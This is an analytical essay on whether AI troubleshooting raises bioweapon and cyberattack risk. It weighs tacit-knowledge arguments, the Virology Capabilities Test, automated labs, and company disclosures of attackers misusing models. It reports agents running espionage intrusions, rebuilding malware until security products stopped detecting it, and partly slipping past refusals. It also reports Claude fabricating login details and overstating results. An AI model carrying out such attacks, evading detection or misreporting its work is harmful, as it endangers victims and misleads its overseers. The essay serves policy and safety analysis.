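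Some people who class troubleshooting as information still worry about it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists troubleshooting as one way language models lower "informational barriers", and regards this lowering of barriers as the most immediate misuse risk. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the danger from the number of people who could succeed. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. These figures come from a simple model that relies partly on expert judgement. The calculation would be the same whether the graduates had learned from written instructions or from interactive help.

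The history may also be a poor guide to less ambitious projects. State programmes wanted weapons that could survive large-scale production and release, and many of their failures came in those later stages. They also had some successes. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, note that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiency. The reader who disagreed with Olvera pointed to a 1984 attack by the Rajneeshee religious group in Oregon, which was far less elaborate than Aum Shinrikyo's efforts. It made hundreds of people ill but killed nobody, so the easier route also did much less harm than the attacks people fear most.

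Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge the importance of tacit knowledge with a different case, that of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer to such cases is that chemicals are more stable than living microbes and vary less with their surroundings. The Norwegian case still shows that a lone attacker can sometimes do difficult laboratory work, but it is unknown whether he would have managed as well with living material.

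In the 2016 review, Lynn Eden asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold for new methods of gene editing, and how anyone would know. For troubleshooting, the best test would be a trial in which beginners work at a real bench, without a mentor, for long enough to fail and try again. All of them would have the internet, including videos and forums, and half would also have a model. If those with the model recovered from failures that stopped the others, and finished much more often, it would be hard to argue that words can't supply what beginners lack. Active Site's trial found no significant gain from AI, which is why people who hold this view cite it. A gain only among trained biologists wouldn't count against the view, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley already expects experts to benefit.

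Troubleshooting help could still count as information even if beginners gained a lot from it, because good information can make a large difference. That label would be in doubt if beginners learned to do something they couldn't do before, such as recognise the next contaminated flask without asking.

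## The view that troubleshooting supplies missing know-how

Other researchers accept that a troubleshooter supplies only words, but think it matters more that those words replace a mentor. They consider troubleshooting a distinct kind of help because no written guide can do a mentor's job. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a website can't help in real time when somebody struggles with a complex and unfamiliar process, but a sufficiently advanced model might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

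### What a mentor passes on

Jefferson and colleagues followed the sociologist Collins's classification of tacit knowledge. His paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) lists five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists when they work side by side. Its example is the sapphire measurement that British physicists took so long to match.

Some of this knowledge is concealed, because the expert guards the tricks of the trade or a journal has no room for them. Some is lost through what Collins calls "mismatched salience". A difficult experiment has countless variables, the expert doesn't realise that one of them needs mentioning, and the learner "does not know the right questions to ask". Some has to be shown or pointed at. Some consists of habits that nobody realises matter, which a visitor picks up by imitation. A fifth kind is like forming a sentence in your native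 language, which people do without knowing how.

A troubleshooter should help most with mismatched salience. The learner doesn't have to know which variable matters, because the failure gives the model a reason to ask about it. Concealed knowledge is harder to supply, since a model can pass on a trick only if it can work it out or somebody has written it down, and habits that nobody has noticed are harder still.

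The sapphire story illustrates most of this. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a good measurement. Chekhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of hanging it, without success. When they emailed him about the problem, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them.

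So someone who wasn't in the room explained three weeks of failure in a few lines of text. A model could have suggested that the crystal was the problem, though it couldn't have looked in the notebook.

Some of what Chekhov taught in person could also have been sent in a message. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread, and he pumped the air out for about half as long before each trial run. Both changes saved the team time on each attempt. His patience was harder to pass on. He would spend days varying the settings by tiny amounts before he believed a disappointing reading. A model can tell a user to be patient, but the Glasgow team kept going through months of failure because they had watched Chekhov work this way and had come to trust him.

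A model that troubleshoots well therefore replaces part of a mentor, and researchers disagree about how large a part. Donoughe, who directed the AI group at SecureBio, reports in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form others can use, and concludes that experts' tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. The essay gives no figures and describes how much expertise is impossible to write down as an open question.

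Brent and McKelvey offer more concrete evidence from conversations with three 2024 models, which they judged to have given accurate guidance on producing a live virus. This supports the claim that models can put the relevant know-how into words, but it doesn't show that a beginner could use the guidance, because nobody in the exercise tried.

### Treating expert troubleshooting as dual-use

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Several models outscored most of the expert virologists who took it. The paper presenting the test argues that expert-level troubleshooting is itself dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm, and that governments and companies should treat it as they treat other dual-use capabilities in the life sciences.

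One of the authors, Dan Hendrycks, explained the reasoning with Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Scientists need a certified facility, security clearance, special training and medical monitoring before they can work with dangerous microbes and begin to acquire the practical skills, so these checks have also limited who gains the know-how. A model that diagnoses failed experiments for anyone with an account provides some of that know-how without the checks. This is a reason to govern troubleshooting ability as well as any list of dangerous facts, since the most useful advice may be harmless on its own and may not appear in any document.

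Hendrycks and Hiscott propose two tiers of access. New users unknown to the company would get a filtered model, which would, for example, withhold detailed instructions for manipulating the most dangerous microbes. Researchers could have the filters removed by showing that their work was beneficial. The paper on the test goes further and proposes giving unfiltered models only to researchers at institutions that meet biosafety standards.

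The commentary also recommends that developers not make expert virology agents easily available to people they haven't vetted, because an agent could carry out steps that a chatbot user has to interpret and perform. It recommends that companies start work on the filters before anyone has proved that the danger is real, since building and refining them can take months.

The weakest part of the case is its estimate of how much chatbots raise the risk of a deliberate release. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that a few hundred virologists have trained at the top programmes, while hundreds of millions of people can use a chatbot, so the chance of a release grows by orders of magnitude. This treats everyone who can question a model as if they had a virologist's skills. Troubleshooting help is only useful to someone who is already attempting the work. The added risk therefore depends on how many people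 want to cause harm, have a place to work and the materials, and would fail without help diagnosing what went wrong. That number could be very small and still justify the filters, because a single success could be catastrophic, but the AI Frontiers article gives no estimate of it.

### How long laboratory skills take to learn

How much a mentor adds also depends on how long people need to learn without one. In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues published a scale of laboratory skills for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They sort know-how by how long it takes to acquire because they think the usual categories group very easy skills with very difficult ones.

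| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | Moving small volumes of liquid, keeping things sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems such as contamination, for which fixes are in print | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it to other equipment, scales or local conditions | Months to years |
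| Diagnosing new failures | Finding the cause of a problem that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only the foundational skills. If so, governments shouldn't count on inexperience to stop an attacker. In passages quoted by Turner (2026) in *October 2026 links*, they add that beginners may get usable results even with imperfect technique, but they don't claim that anyone who learns the basics will immediately be equipped to make a weapon.

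The times in the table are estimates by scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Donoughe and Jasper Götting, a co-author of the post, also worked on the virology test, so the test and the scale aren't independent assessments of the problem.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who take part in the iGEM competition each year. These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they can learn it alone, because students have teachers and iGEM teams have academic mentors. The post also mentions teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, a more relevant example because they are closer to learning alone.

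### Decisive, or only faster

The scale is a problem for the idea that AI troubleshooting is decisive. It puts learning to diagnose common failures at weeks to months and learning to diagnose new ones at years. A model that could diagnose new failures would save a beginner years of training, but the simplest harmful projects would only need help with common failures, whose fixes a beginner can already look up. So if SecureBio is right about the simplest projects, the overall danger is greater than many people assume, and AI's share of it is smaller. Expert troubleshooting, which the virology test is meant to measure, would matter more for ambitious projects.

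By the table's rough estimate, a mentor's supervision cuts the time needed to learn the most basic skills from weeks to days. That is a big saving, but the learner acquires the skills with or without a mentor.

A small experiment at Anthropic in 2024 points in the same direction. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with the company's model Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, so Anthropic saw no sign of uplift. It concluded that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have suggested. Eight people are too few to settle that, but a troubleshooter has little to offer people whose experiments work. Romero-Severson and colleagues had a similar problem in their pilot at Los Alamos, where people without AI mostly managed the procedure, sometimes with an expert's help. They recommend that future studies add obstacles that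 are hard to diagnose, such as mislabelled samples.

Persistence can also take the place of a mentor. The Norwegian bomber whom Brent and McKelvey discuss had no scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* emphasises that he repeatedly troubleshot unexpected problems with the help of online sources. He evidently didn't need an AI model, though one might have saved him time.

He could keep trying until the work succeeded, but some people run out of materials or money, get discouraged, or fear discovery. Whether help is decisive depends largely on how many failed attempts a person can make.

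### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how this works. The percentages are invented and describe no real project.

Suppose a task has four steps that must be completed in order, and the materials allow three attempts at each. A beginner has a 30% chance of success on any attempt, independent of the others. The chance of failing all three attempts at a step is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the beginner has about a 66% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all four is 0.66⁴, or about 19%.

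In this example, a troubleshooter can't help with the first attempt, because nothing has gone wrong yet, but a correct diagnosis raises the chance of success on the second and third attempts to 60%.

| Help after a failure | Chance on second and third attempts | Chance of passing one step | Chance of finishing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 66% | 19% |
| Correct diagnosis | 60% | 89% | 62% |
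| Advice that is often wrong | 35% on average | 70% | 25% |

Correct diagnosis makes success at a single step about a third more likely, but it more than triples the chance of finishing the task, because the steps come in series and the gains multiply. The effect is larger in longer tasks. With ten steps, the unaided beginner would finish 1.5% of the time and the beginner with correct diagnoses 30% of the time. A study that tested one step at a time could therefore find only a modest benefit even if the benefit over the whole task was large.

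Most of the gain disappears when the advice is unreliable. If half the advice is right and gives the beginner a 60% chance, and the other half is wrong and cuts the chance to 10%, the average is 35%. The beginner then finishes 25% of the time, barely better than with no help.

Even that assumes that a model which was wrong the first time has a fresh chance of being right the second time. The repeated errors in *Operon-S1* give reason to doubt that. If the model is instead equally likely, at each step, to be right both times or wrong both times, the chance of finishing falls to 19%, the same as the beginner's starting chance.

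The result also depends heavily on the limit of three attempts. Without it, everyone would finish eventually, and the troubleshooter would only make them faster, by cutting the average number of attempts per step from 3.3 to 2.2. If each attempt took a week, the whole task would take a little under nine weeks instead of about thirteen.

A very determined person will keep trying almost without limit, so correct diagnoses add little. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the example of someone with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure. With unlimited materials, this person would finish the four steps 91% of the time without help and 95% of the time with correct diagnoses. Advice also adds little when the steps are easy. If every attempt had an 80% chance of success, 97% of beginners would finish within three attempts at each step without any advice.

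So AI troubleshooting makes the biggest difference to people who fail often and can make only a few attempts. Someone doing simple work with plenty of time gains speed, which could still matter if it let them finish before anyone noticed. Sandbrink's worry that AI could tempt more people to try applies to both groups.

Treating attempts as independent probably makes the model wrong in two opposite ways. If the young researcher in Belgium really did have the wrong water, repeating the work with it would never have helped him, and in such cases the table understates the value of a diagnosis. But people also improve with practice, even without advice, which would raise the chances of a beginner who works alone.

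### Hands, bad advice and poor reports

Critics can object that advice doesn't teach manual skill, a limit that Sandbrink also expected. Abi Olvera's essay for Second Thoughts gives the example of a written procedure that says to move a liquid gently. How gently depends on the molecule, the tool, and the liquid's volume and thickness, and experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure as a guitarist adjusts the pressure on a string. A beginner following the same instruction can ruin the sample without knowing why.

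A troubleshooter could at least explain why an attempt failed. If it identifies rough handling as the cause of a damaged sample, the beginner knows what to practise, and SecureBio estimates that such techniques take weeks to learn without supervision. But a mentor at the bench can correct a movement as it happens, while a model that works from text only gets a description afterwards. Live video might narrow the gap, but in the preparatory sessions at Los Alamos, some volunteers had trouble giving the camera a good view of their work, and some complained that the model interrupted them too often with questions.

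In the illustrative model, correct diagnosis of all four steps raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 62%. If one step depends entirely on manual skill and gains nothing from advice, the chance rises to 46% instead. With two such steps, it rises to 34%. The objection is therefore strong for tasks that are mostly manual and weaker for tasks where manual skill is one difficulty among several.

Wrong advice is a more serious problem because it can cancel the benefit altogether, and a beginner usually can't tell from the advice itself that it is wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice to beginners in Active Site's trial.

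Human mentors make mistakes too. Chekhov told the Glasgow team that a poor crystal was a good one, and they spent three weeks on it. They still trusted him because they had tested his prediction that a change would make the readings worse, and it was right. A beginner could test a model the same way, without understanding its explanations, by asking what each change should do and checking whether it does. But this method needs many attempts with quick results, and someone with only three attempts can hardly spare any to test the adviser.

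Even an accurate troubleshooter depends on what the user reports, so the user still needs some of the know-how that the model, as a mentor, is supposed to supply. A beginner who doesn't know the right questions probably won't know which details to mention either. A mentor in the room can see that the lid was off or that the incubator door doesn't shut. A model has to prompt the user to check, and the user then has to look in the right place and recognise what they see.

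Better models reduce this problem but don't remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written requests much worse than 2026 models did. They think beginners who get repeated feedback from a model could become "good enough" at laboratory work to pose a potential threat. A newer model may guess what a vague report means or prompt the user for the missing detail. It still can't recover something the user never observed, such as an incubator's overnight temperature, unless an instrument recorded it.

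## The view that troubleshooting becomes doing once AI can act on its own diagnosis

When a program crashes, the computer usually records what went wrong, so an AI with access to it doesn't need a person to notice or describe the failure. The AI can read the error message, change the code and run the program again. People who hold a third view of troubleshooting think advice becomes execution at this point, because the AI carries out its own fix and gets the result directly. Hendrycks and Hiscott made a similar distinction when they recommended keeping virology agents away from people whom developers haven't vetted.

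Software is the clearest case because everything exchanged during troubleshooting is text, including the error message, the corrected code and the command that runs it. With a yeast culture, a person still has to handle the flask, even when the advice is good.

### Four stages of debugging

Suppose the owner of the temperature script joins a weather club and wants the script to post an average on the club's website every night. The script crashes again, and an AI could give four degrees of help.

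| Stage | What the AI does | What the owner still does |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the error | Explains that the script met text where it needed a number | Works out a repair, types it in and runs the script |
| Rewriting the code | Supplies a corrected line | Pastes it in, runs the script and reports what happens |
| Repairing in a sandbox | Edits and reruns the script on a copy of the data until it works | Checks the result and decides whether to use it |
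| Running it for real | Runs the script on the club's live website and repairs whatever fails there | Sets the goal and gives permission |

A sandbox is a closed-off copy of a computer system, where a mistake can't affect anything outside it. In a cyberattack, the live system belongs to the target.

People who regard troubleshooting as information would put the boundary between rewriting the code and repairing it in a sandbox, because a rewrite is still only words. But their reasons for expecting little from words apply poorly to code. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners lack the judgement to adapt advice to their own laboratory, whereas the owner of the script can paste in a corrected line without adapting it.

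People who compare a troubleshooter to a mentor think the important change comes earlier, when the user goes from reading a written guide to getting an explanation of their particular error. A good explanation may also help the user deal with the next error alone. The comparison fails when the AI fixes the script itself in a sandbox, because a mentor who takes over the keyboard leaves the learner with a working script but no new skill.

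On the third view, the boundary also falls at the sandbox, because there nobody has to report each failure back to the model. This reason doesn't depend on the AI having stopped producing words, since an agent's commands are words too. On a stricter version of the view, the boundary would fall where the AI acts on a live system, since a repair in a sandbox harms nobody.

An AI that builds and tests a working tool has already carried out a step of the task, which is enough to count as execution uplift. Whether it has also taken part in an attack depends on what happens after the tool leaves the sandbox.

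### Cheap attempts and reliable checks

Removing a person who only pastes messages back and forth matters because people get tired of pasting. Suppose, as an invented example, that each proposed fix has an independent one-in-ten chance of working. A person who gives up after five rounds succeeds 41% of the time, while an agent that runs fifty rounds overnight succeeds more than 99% of the time with no better advice. With an agent, an impatient user can make as many attempts as a very determined one, provided that each attempt uses almost no resources.

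An agent that repeats the same wrong diagnosis, however, can fail fifty times as easily as five.

The agent also needs a reliable way to tell when it has succeeded. The temperature script once ran without an error and gave an average of 30 degrees for a Scottish garden. An agent told to keep going until the script finished would have stopped there and reported that figure. To catch the mistake, it would have needed another test, such as comparing the result with data from the local weather station. The view is therefore most convincing for tasks where a machine can check the result quickly and correctly, as it can for some tasks in cyberattacks.

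### Debugging help in early 2024

The first detailed company disclosures described much more modest help. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported on five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. All five had asked language models for help with scripts or other code. According to Microsoft, the Iranian group also wanted help with "troubleshooting errors", the North Korean group with technical problems, and one of the two Chinese groups with finding and fixing mistakes in code. The model refused that Chinese group's requests for code that might have had a malicious purpose.

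These requests belong to the explaining and rewriting stages. Microsoft said the five groups were using AI as "another productivity tool" and that it had found no significant attacks using the models it was monitoring. OpenAI closed the groups' accounts and said its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. It based this judgement on earlier tests in which outside experts compared GPT-4 with publicly available tools that didn't use AI, so the judgement is little evidence of how much time the groups saved.

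Attackers have kept using this ordinary kind of help. Microsoft's March 2026 update, *AI as tradecraft*, still lists writing and debugging malware among their uses of AI, along with office work such as writing job applications and summarising stolen data.

### An agent that did most of an attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic wrote that they had used AI "not just as an advisor" but to carry out the attacks.

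Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and built the system that directed the model, then stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Between those decisions, the model looked for weaknesses, wrote code to test them and used the results to continue, so it was troubleshooting on live systems without a person relaying the failures to it.

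The model also made mistakes that a simple check for success might not catch. It sometimes reported login details it had made up, or claimed to have obtained secret information that was actually public. These results could pass for success until somebody tried to use them. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

A single campaign doesn't show how attackers usually work with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's actions to a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods, producing 13,873 observations.

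Most of the activity was preparation. AI was used to develop malware by 560 accounts, or 67%, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into. But these figures don't correspond exactly to the four stages. Someone developing malware may have received only a few lines of code or had an agent build and test the whole program, and someone moving through a network may have asked for advice and typed every command themselves.

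Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat that the person poses, the model's contribution, and the harm that occurred or could have occurred. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so the result is zero if any factor is zero. Someone who had built working malware but had no known victim could therefore score zero. The researchers added their factors instead to avoid this. Work in a sandbox can thus raise the score before anyone uses it on a target, but the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

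The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Some of the work also moved from preparation towards live operations. Observations of people using AI to develop their own tools fell by 12%, while observations of people using it to look for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in scores, because investigators who learn to recognise serious attackers will find more of them.

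Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between people who used Claude through an agent and people who used an ordinary chat window. This seems to count against the third view, because if it matters so much whether an AI can act on its own diagnosis, the people who used an agent should have posed a greater risk.

But this comparison is based on which software people used, while the view is about what they had the AI do with it. Some people use an agent only to rewrite a script, and others build their own agent around a model. Four-fifths of the people in the study misused Claude Code, so having access to an agent did little to distinguish them from each other.

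Users' activities were more informative. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This supports the view only weakly, because the scoring gives such activities a heavy weight, which accounts for part of the difference.

The espionage campaign of November 2025 supports the view better. It received the maximum score of 100 although it used only 30 of the methods in the catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the attackers' agent linked one step to the next and decided what to do along the way.

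### Building the tools and running the repairs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Two of them illustrate the difference between building a tool and keeping it working in the field.

In one case, an Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts to develop tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude helped engineer and test the tools, but Anthropic found that the attacker had not used Claude in live operations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent with requests that looked more ordinary. The attacker still had to deploy the tools and find out whether they worked on real victims.

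The other case involved a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's tools. When a product detected a tool, the agents changed, rebuilt and retested the tool until the products no longer detected it. The tool then went back into use. People intervened mainly to improve the agents' standing instructions.

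The agents carried out the whole troubleshooting loop without a person. They also had the kind of clear test that makes such a loop effective, since a security product either detects a program or doesn't. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to recognise a tool, because attackers then had to build another. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them.

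Even so, an attacker can hand over all of the troubleshooting and still direct the operation. Here a person chose each target, so Anthropic places this group in the middle of its range of autonomy, between people who used Claude as an engineering assistant and people whose agents worked for hours or days with hardly any supervision.

Testing in a sandbox can be a very short step from attacking a real target. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had agents look for unknown flaws in security products and test each idea on copies in the group's own laboratory. One of these efforts found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In another part of the same operation, the group tried to break into government organisations' equipment of the same kinds.

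Working with Claude, a lone French-speaking activist developed and debugged a way into websites in a practice setup, then got into at least four real ones in the same campaign. For such a user, sandbox testing is an early part of the attack, so knowing that an AI helped only at that stage offers little reassurance. The stricter version of the view, which counts troubleshooting as doing only once the AI acts on a target, would exclude much of the work because it was already complete by then.

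Anthropic also cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. Several of the most serious break-ins in the September cases came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the damage depends on what the attackers reach and what they do with it. Even if the third view is right about when troubleshooting becomes execution, it does not follow that execution is always the more dangerous kind of help.

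### Notable cases and the missing comparison

Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how many attackers let agents carry out repairs. The 832 accounts give a broader picture, but Guru and colleagues included accounts only when they knew enough about the activity to match it to the catalogue, which probably excluded many people who asked a few questions and left.

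Neither collection includes attackers who escaped Anthropic's notice, used only other companies' models, or ran a model on their own computers. The published cases probably make the average attacker look more ambitious than he is, and they may leave out some of the most careful attackers.

For the same reason, the contrast between 2024 and 2026 is only rough evidence of a trend. Microsoft and OpenAI described five government-linked groups using early chatbots, while Anthropic later described a mix of spies, criminals and activists using its own, much more capable models. The models' abilities did change, since the 2024 disclosures described nothing like an agent that could run most of an espionage campaign. It is much less certain how quickly attackers in general adopted such agents.

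The disclosures also show that people used AI, without establishing how much extra harm it made possible. Anthropic tries to judge this uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but its investigators had no similar group working without AI to compare with.

This matters more in some cases than in others. State espionage groups were building and replacing their own tools long before they had AI, so the Russian-speaking group may have gained mostly speed. The French-speaking activist is a more persuasive example of uplift, because one person got inside at least 14 of 42 organisations and built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of personal data. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. That estimate is informed, but evidence of what the activist could do without AI would strengthen it.

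An experiment could measure more directly how much it helps to let a model run its own fixes. People of similar skill would get the same broken but harmless program. Some would have a model that only advises, and the rest would have the same model allowed to run its fixes. If both groups repaired the program equally often and equally fast, a line drawn at whether the model can run code in a sandbox would have little practical importance. A large gap would show that running the fixes adds something beyond the quality of the advice.

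### When the failure is physical

One of the September cases shows where a software loop comes to depend on physical work. Anthropic found that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Agents could do much of the work of building the software and flying the rocket in simulation, since both happen on a computer. The group then test-fired a real rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. People had to build the rocket, launch it and report the failure, much as the pupil reported on the flask. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service. People also did any laboratory work in the biological cases from the same investigation.

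A laboratory that runs itself could remove some of these human steps. AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is one of the most complete attempts so far. Its builders, Wu, Wang and colleagues, described an early version in July 2025 in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published the finished study on 4 November 2026.

In earlier automated laboratories, experts usually set up the instruments and fixed the procedure in advance, and AI helped with separate parts such as reading papers or analysing data. AutoDNA's agents carry out the whole process, as 江 (2026) explains in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*. They search the literature, choose the materials, plan the experiment, write the code for the instruments, run it, analyse the results and use them to revise the next plan. In one demonstration, the system stored digital data in DNA and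 read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations.

AutoDNA has something like a sandbox. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, it checks the instrument code in a simulation before running it. The simulation could catch an instruction to measure a sample before the sample is in the instrument. A mistake about the chemistry is harder to catch this way because the simulation would have to predict how the real materials behave.

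AutoDNA still needed people. As Turner points out, they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals and refilled the supplies. They also stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, with no cells or animals. AutoDNA can therefore act on its own results in some experiments, but it depends on people when a machine breaks down in a way the agents can't repair.

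These people don't have to be the ones who ask for the experiment. Someone could type a request and receive a result without knowing how to prepare a sample, because the builders and technicians have already supplied that skill. To the user, this looks very much like execution. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist quoted by Turner, worries that "you set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop". But the user needs access to a costly laboratory and its staff's cooperation, which somebody hiding a weapons project would find much harder to get than access to a chatbot. As Turner notes, the study doesn't show that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work.

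Having staff doesn't by itself make a laboratory less automated. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a framework for judging automated laboratories, defines them as places where people mainly carry out maintenance and support procedures that machines have generated, while remaining accountable for safety. In a sense the pupil with the flask was already working this way, carrying out each step the model chose. The important difference is that AutoDNA's instruments return their measurements to the agents, whereas the pupil had to notice the smell and think of mentioning it.

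### Improving an experiment and repairing one

Most published successes of self-running laboratories involve improving a process that already works. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a study by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, connected a language model to an automated laboratory that made proteins without living cells. Over repeated rounds of experiments, the system cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% from the previous best and raised the yield per litre by 27%. This task suits a closed loop because the model can compare cost and yield from round to round. Diagnosing an unexpected failure is harder because the measurements that would explain it may not exist.

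ProtoPilot, a system from Shanghai AI Lab and a subsidiary of the sequencing company MGI, comes closer to troubleshooting. 范 (2026), in *华大智造联合上海人工智能实验室发布“Physical AI”成果*, reports that when a DNA assembly experiment went wrong, ProtoPilot identified a likely cause and wrote a corrected plan. This is the diagnosis and fix a human adviser would have supplied. A single example from a product launch doesn't show how often its diagnoses are right.

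The main obstacle is that biological experiments can fail without producing anything like an error message. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual changes among the reasons these experiments are hard to automate. If two tubes get swapped, every instrument may work perfectly and return a clear measurement of the wrong sample. An agent that relies on that measurement will then revise a sound plan, and more attempts don't help much.

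An automated laboratory can complete its experiments and still produce wrong conclusions about what it has made. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials, reported in *Nature* that it had produced dozens of them within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

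## Whether AI models can diagnose real laboratory failures

The three views rest partly on different guesses about how often a model's diagnosis is right. A model can only replace a mentor if it usually finds the cause of a failure, and an agent that acts on a wrong diagnosis fails again sooner. Researchers have measured this skill mainly with written tests, in which a model reads about a failed experiment and must work out what went wrong. Leading models now outscore most experts on several of these tests, but it is much less clear how well a high score predicts useful help at a bench.

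### How the virology test works

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists, each with at least a year of graduate research, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team then removed the questions that people from outside the field answered correctly with a web search, which left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

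The questions cover virology methods that someone could misuse, along with closely related ones. The team left out general laboratory techniques and a small amount of material they considered too hazardous.

Each question describes an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. In an invented example using the yeast from the school project, the broth is cloudy and smells foul, and a second flask that never contained yeast is also cloudy. The model would have to select the true statements about this result.

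- Something other than yeast is probably growing in the broth.
- The yeast was the source of the contamination.
- The broth or the glass was probably not sterile.
- Adding more yeast will rescue the culture.

The first and third are true. A pupil who selects only the first gets no marks, despite having understood most of the problem. Someone guessing at random would get this question right about one time in 16, and a question with ten statements about one time in 1,000.

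Thirty-six expert virologists, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions from the areas in which they considered themselves strongest. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each expert on the questions that expert had answered, o3 outscored 34 of the 36. An older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, had already beaten the median expert.

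### Why the experts scored so low

The experts' score of 22% is low largely because a question counts as correct only if the person judges every statement in it correctly. If every question had six statements and a person judged each one independently, someone who was right about 78% of the statements would get about 22% of the questions, and someone who was right about 87% would get about 43%. On these assumptions, o3 made noticeably fewer mistakes than the typical expert, but it didn't know twice as much virology.

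The models' scores also depend on the answer key, which records what a few virologists agreed was the correct answer to each question. SecureBio found that individual experts were worse at matching this consensus than it had expected. SecureBio suggests that the models do well because their training text contains the views of a whole field, so their answers reflect a kind of "wisdom of the crowd".

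Scientists with a failed experiment often get help this way, by asking several colleagues who have each used the technique slightly differently. A model that gives the consensus answer saves them those conversations. But the consensus is about laboratories in general, so it may miss a local cause such as the water suspected in Belgium.

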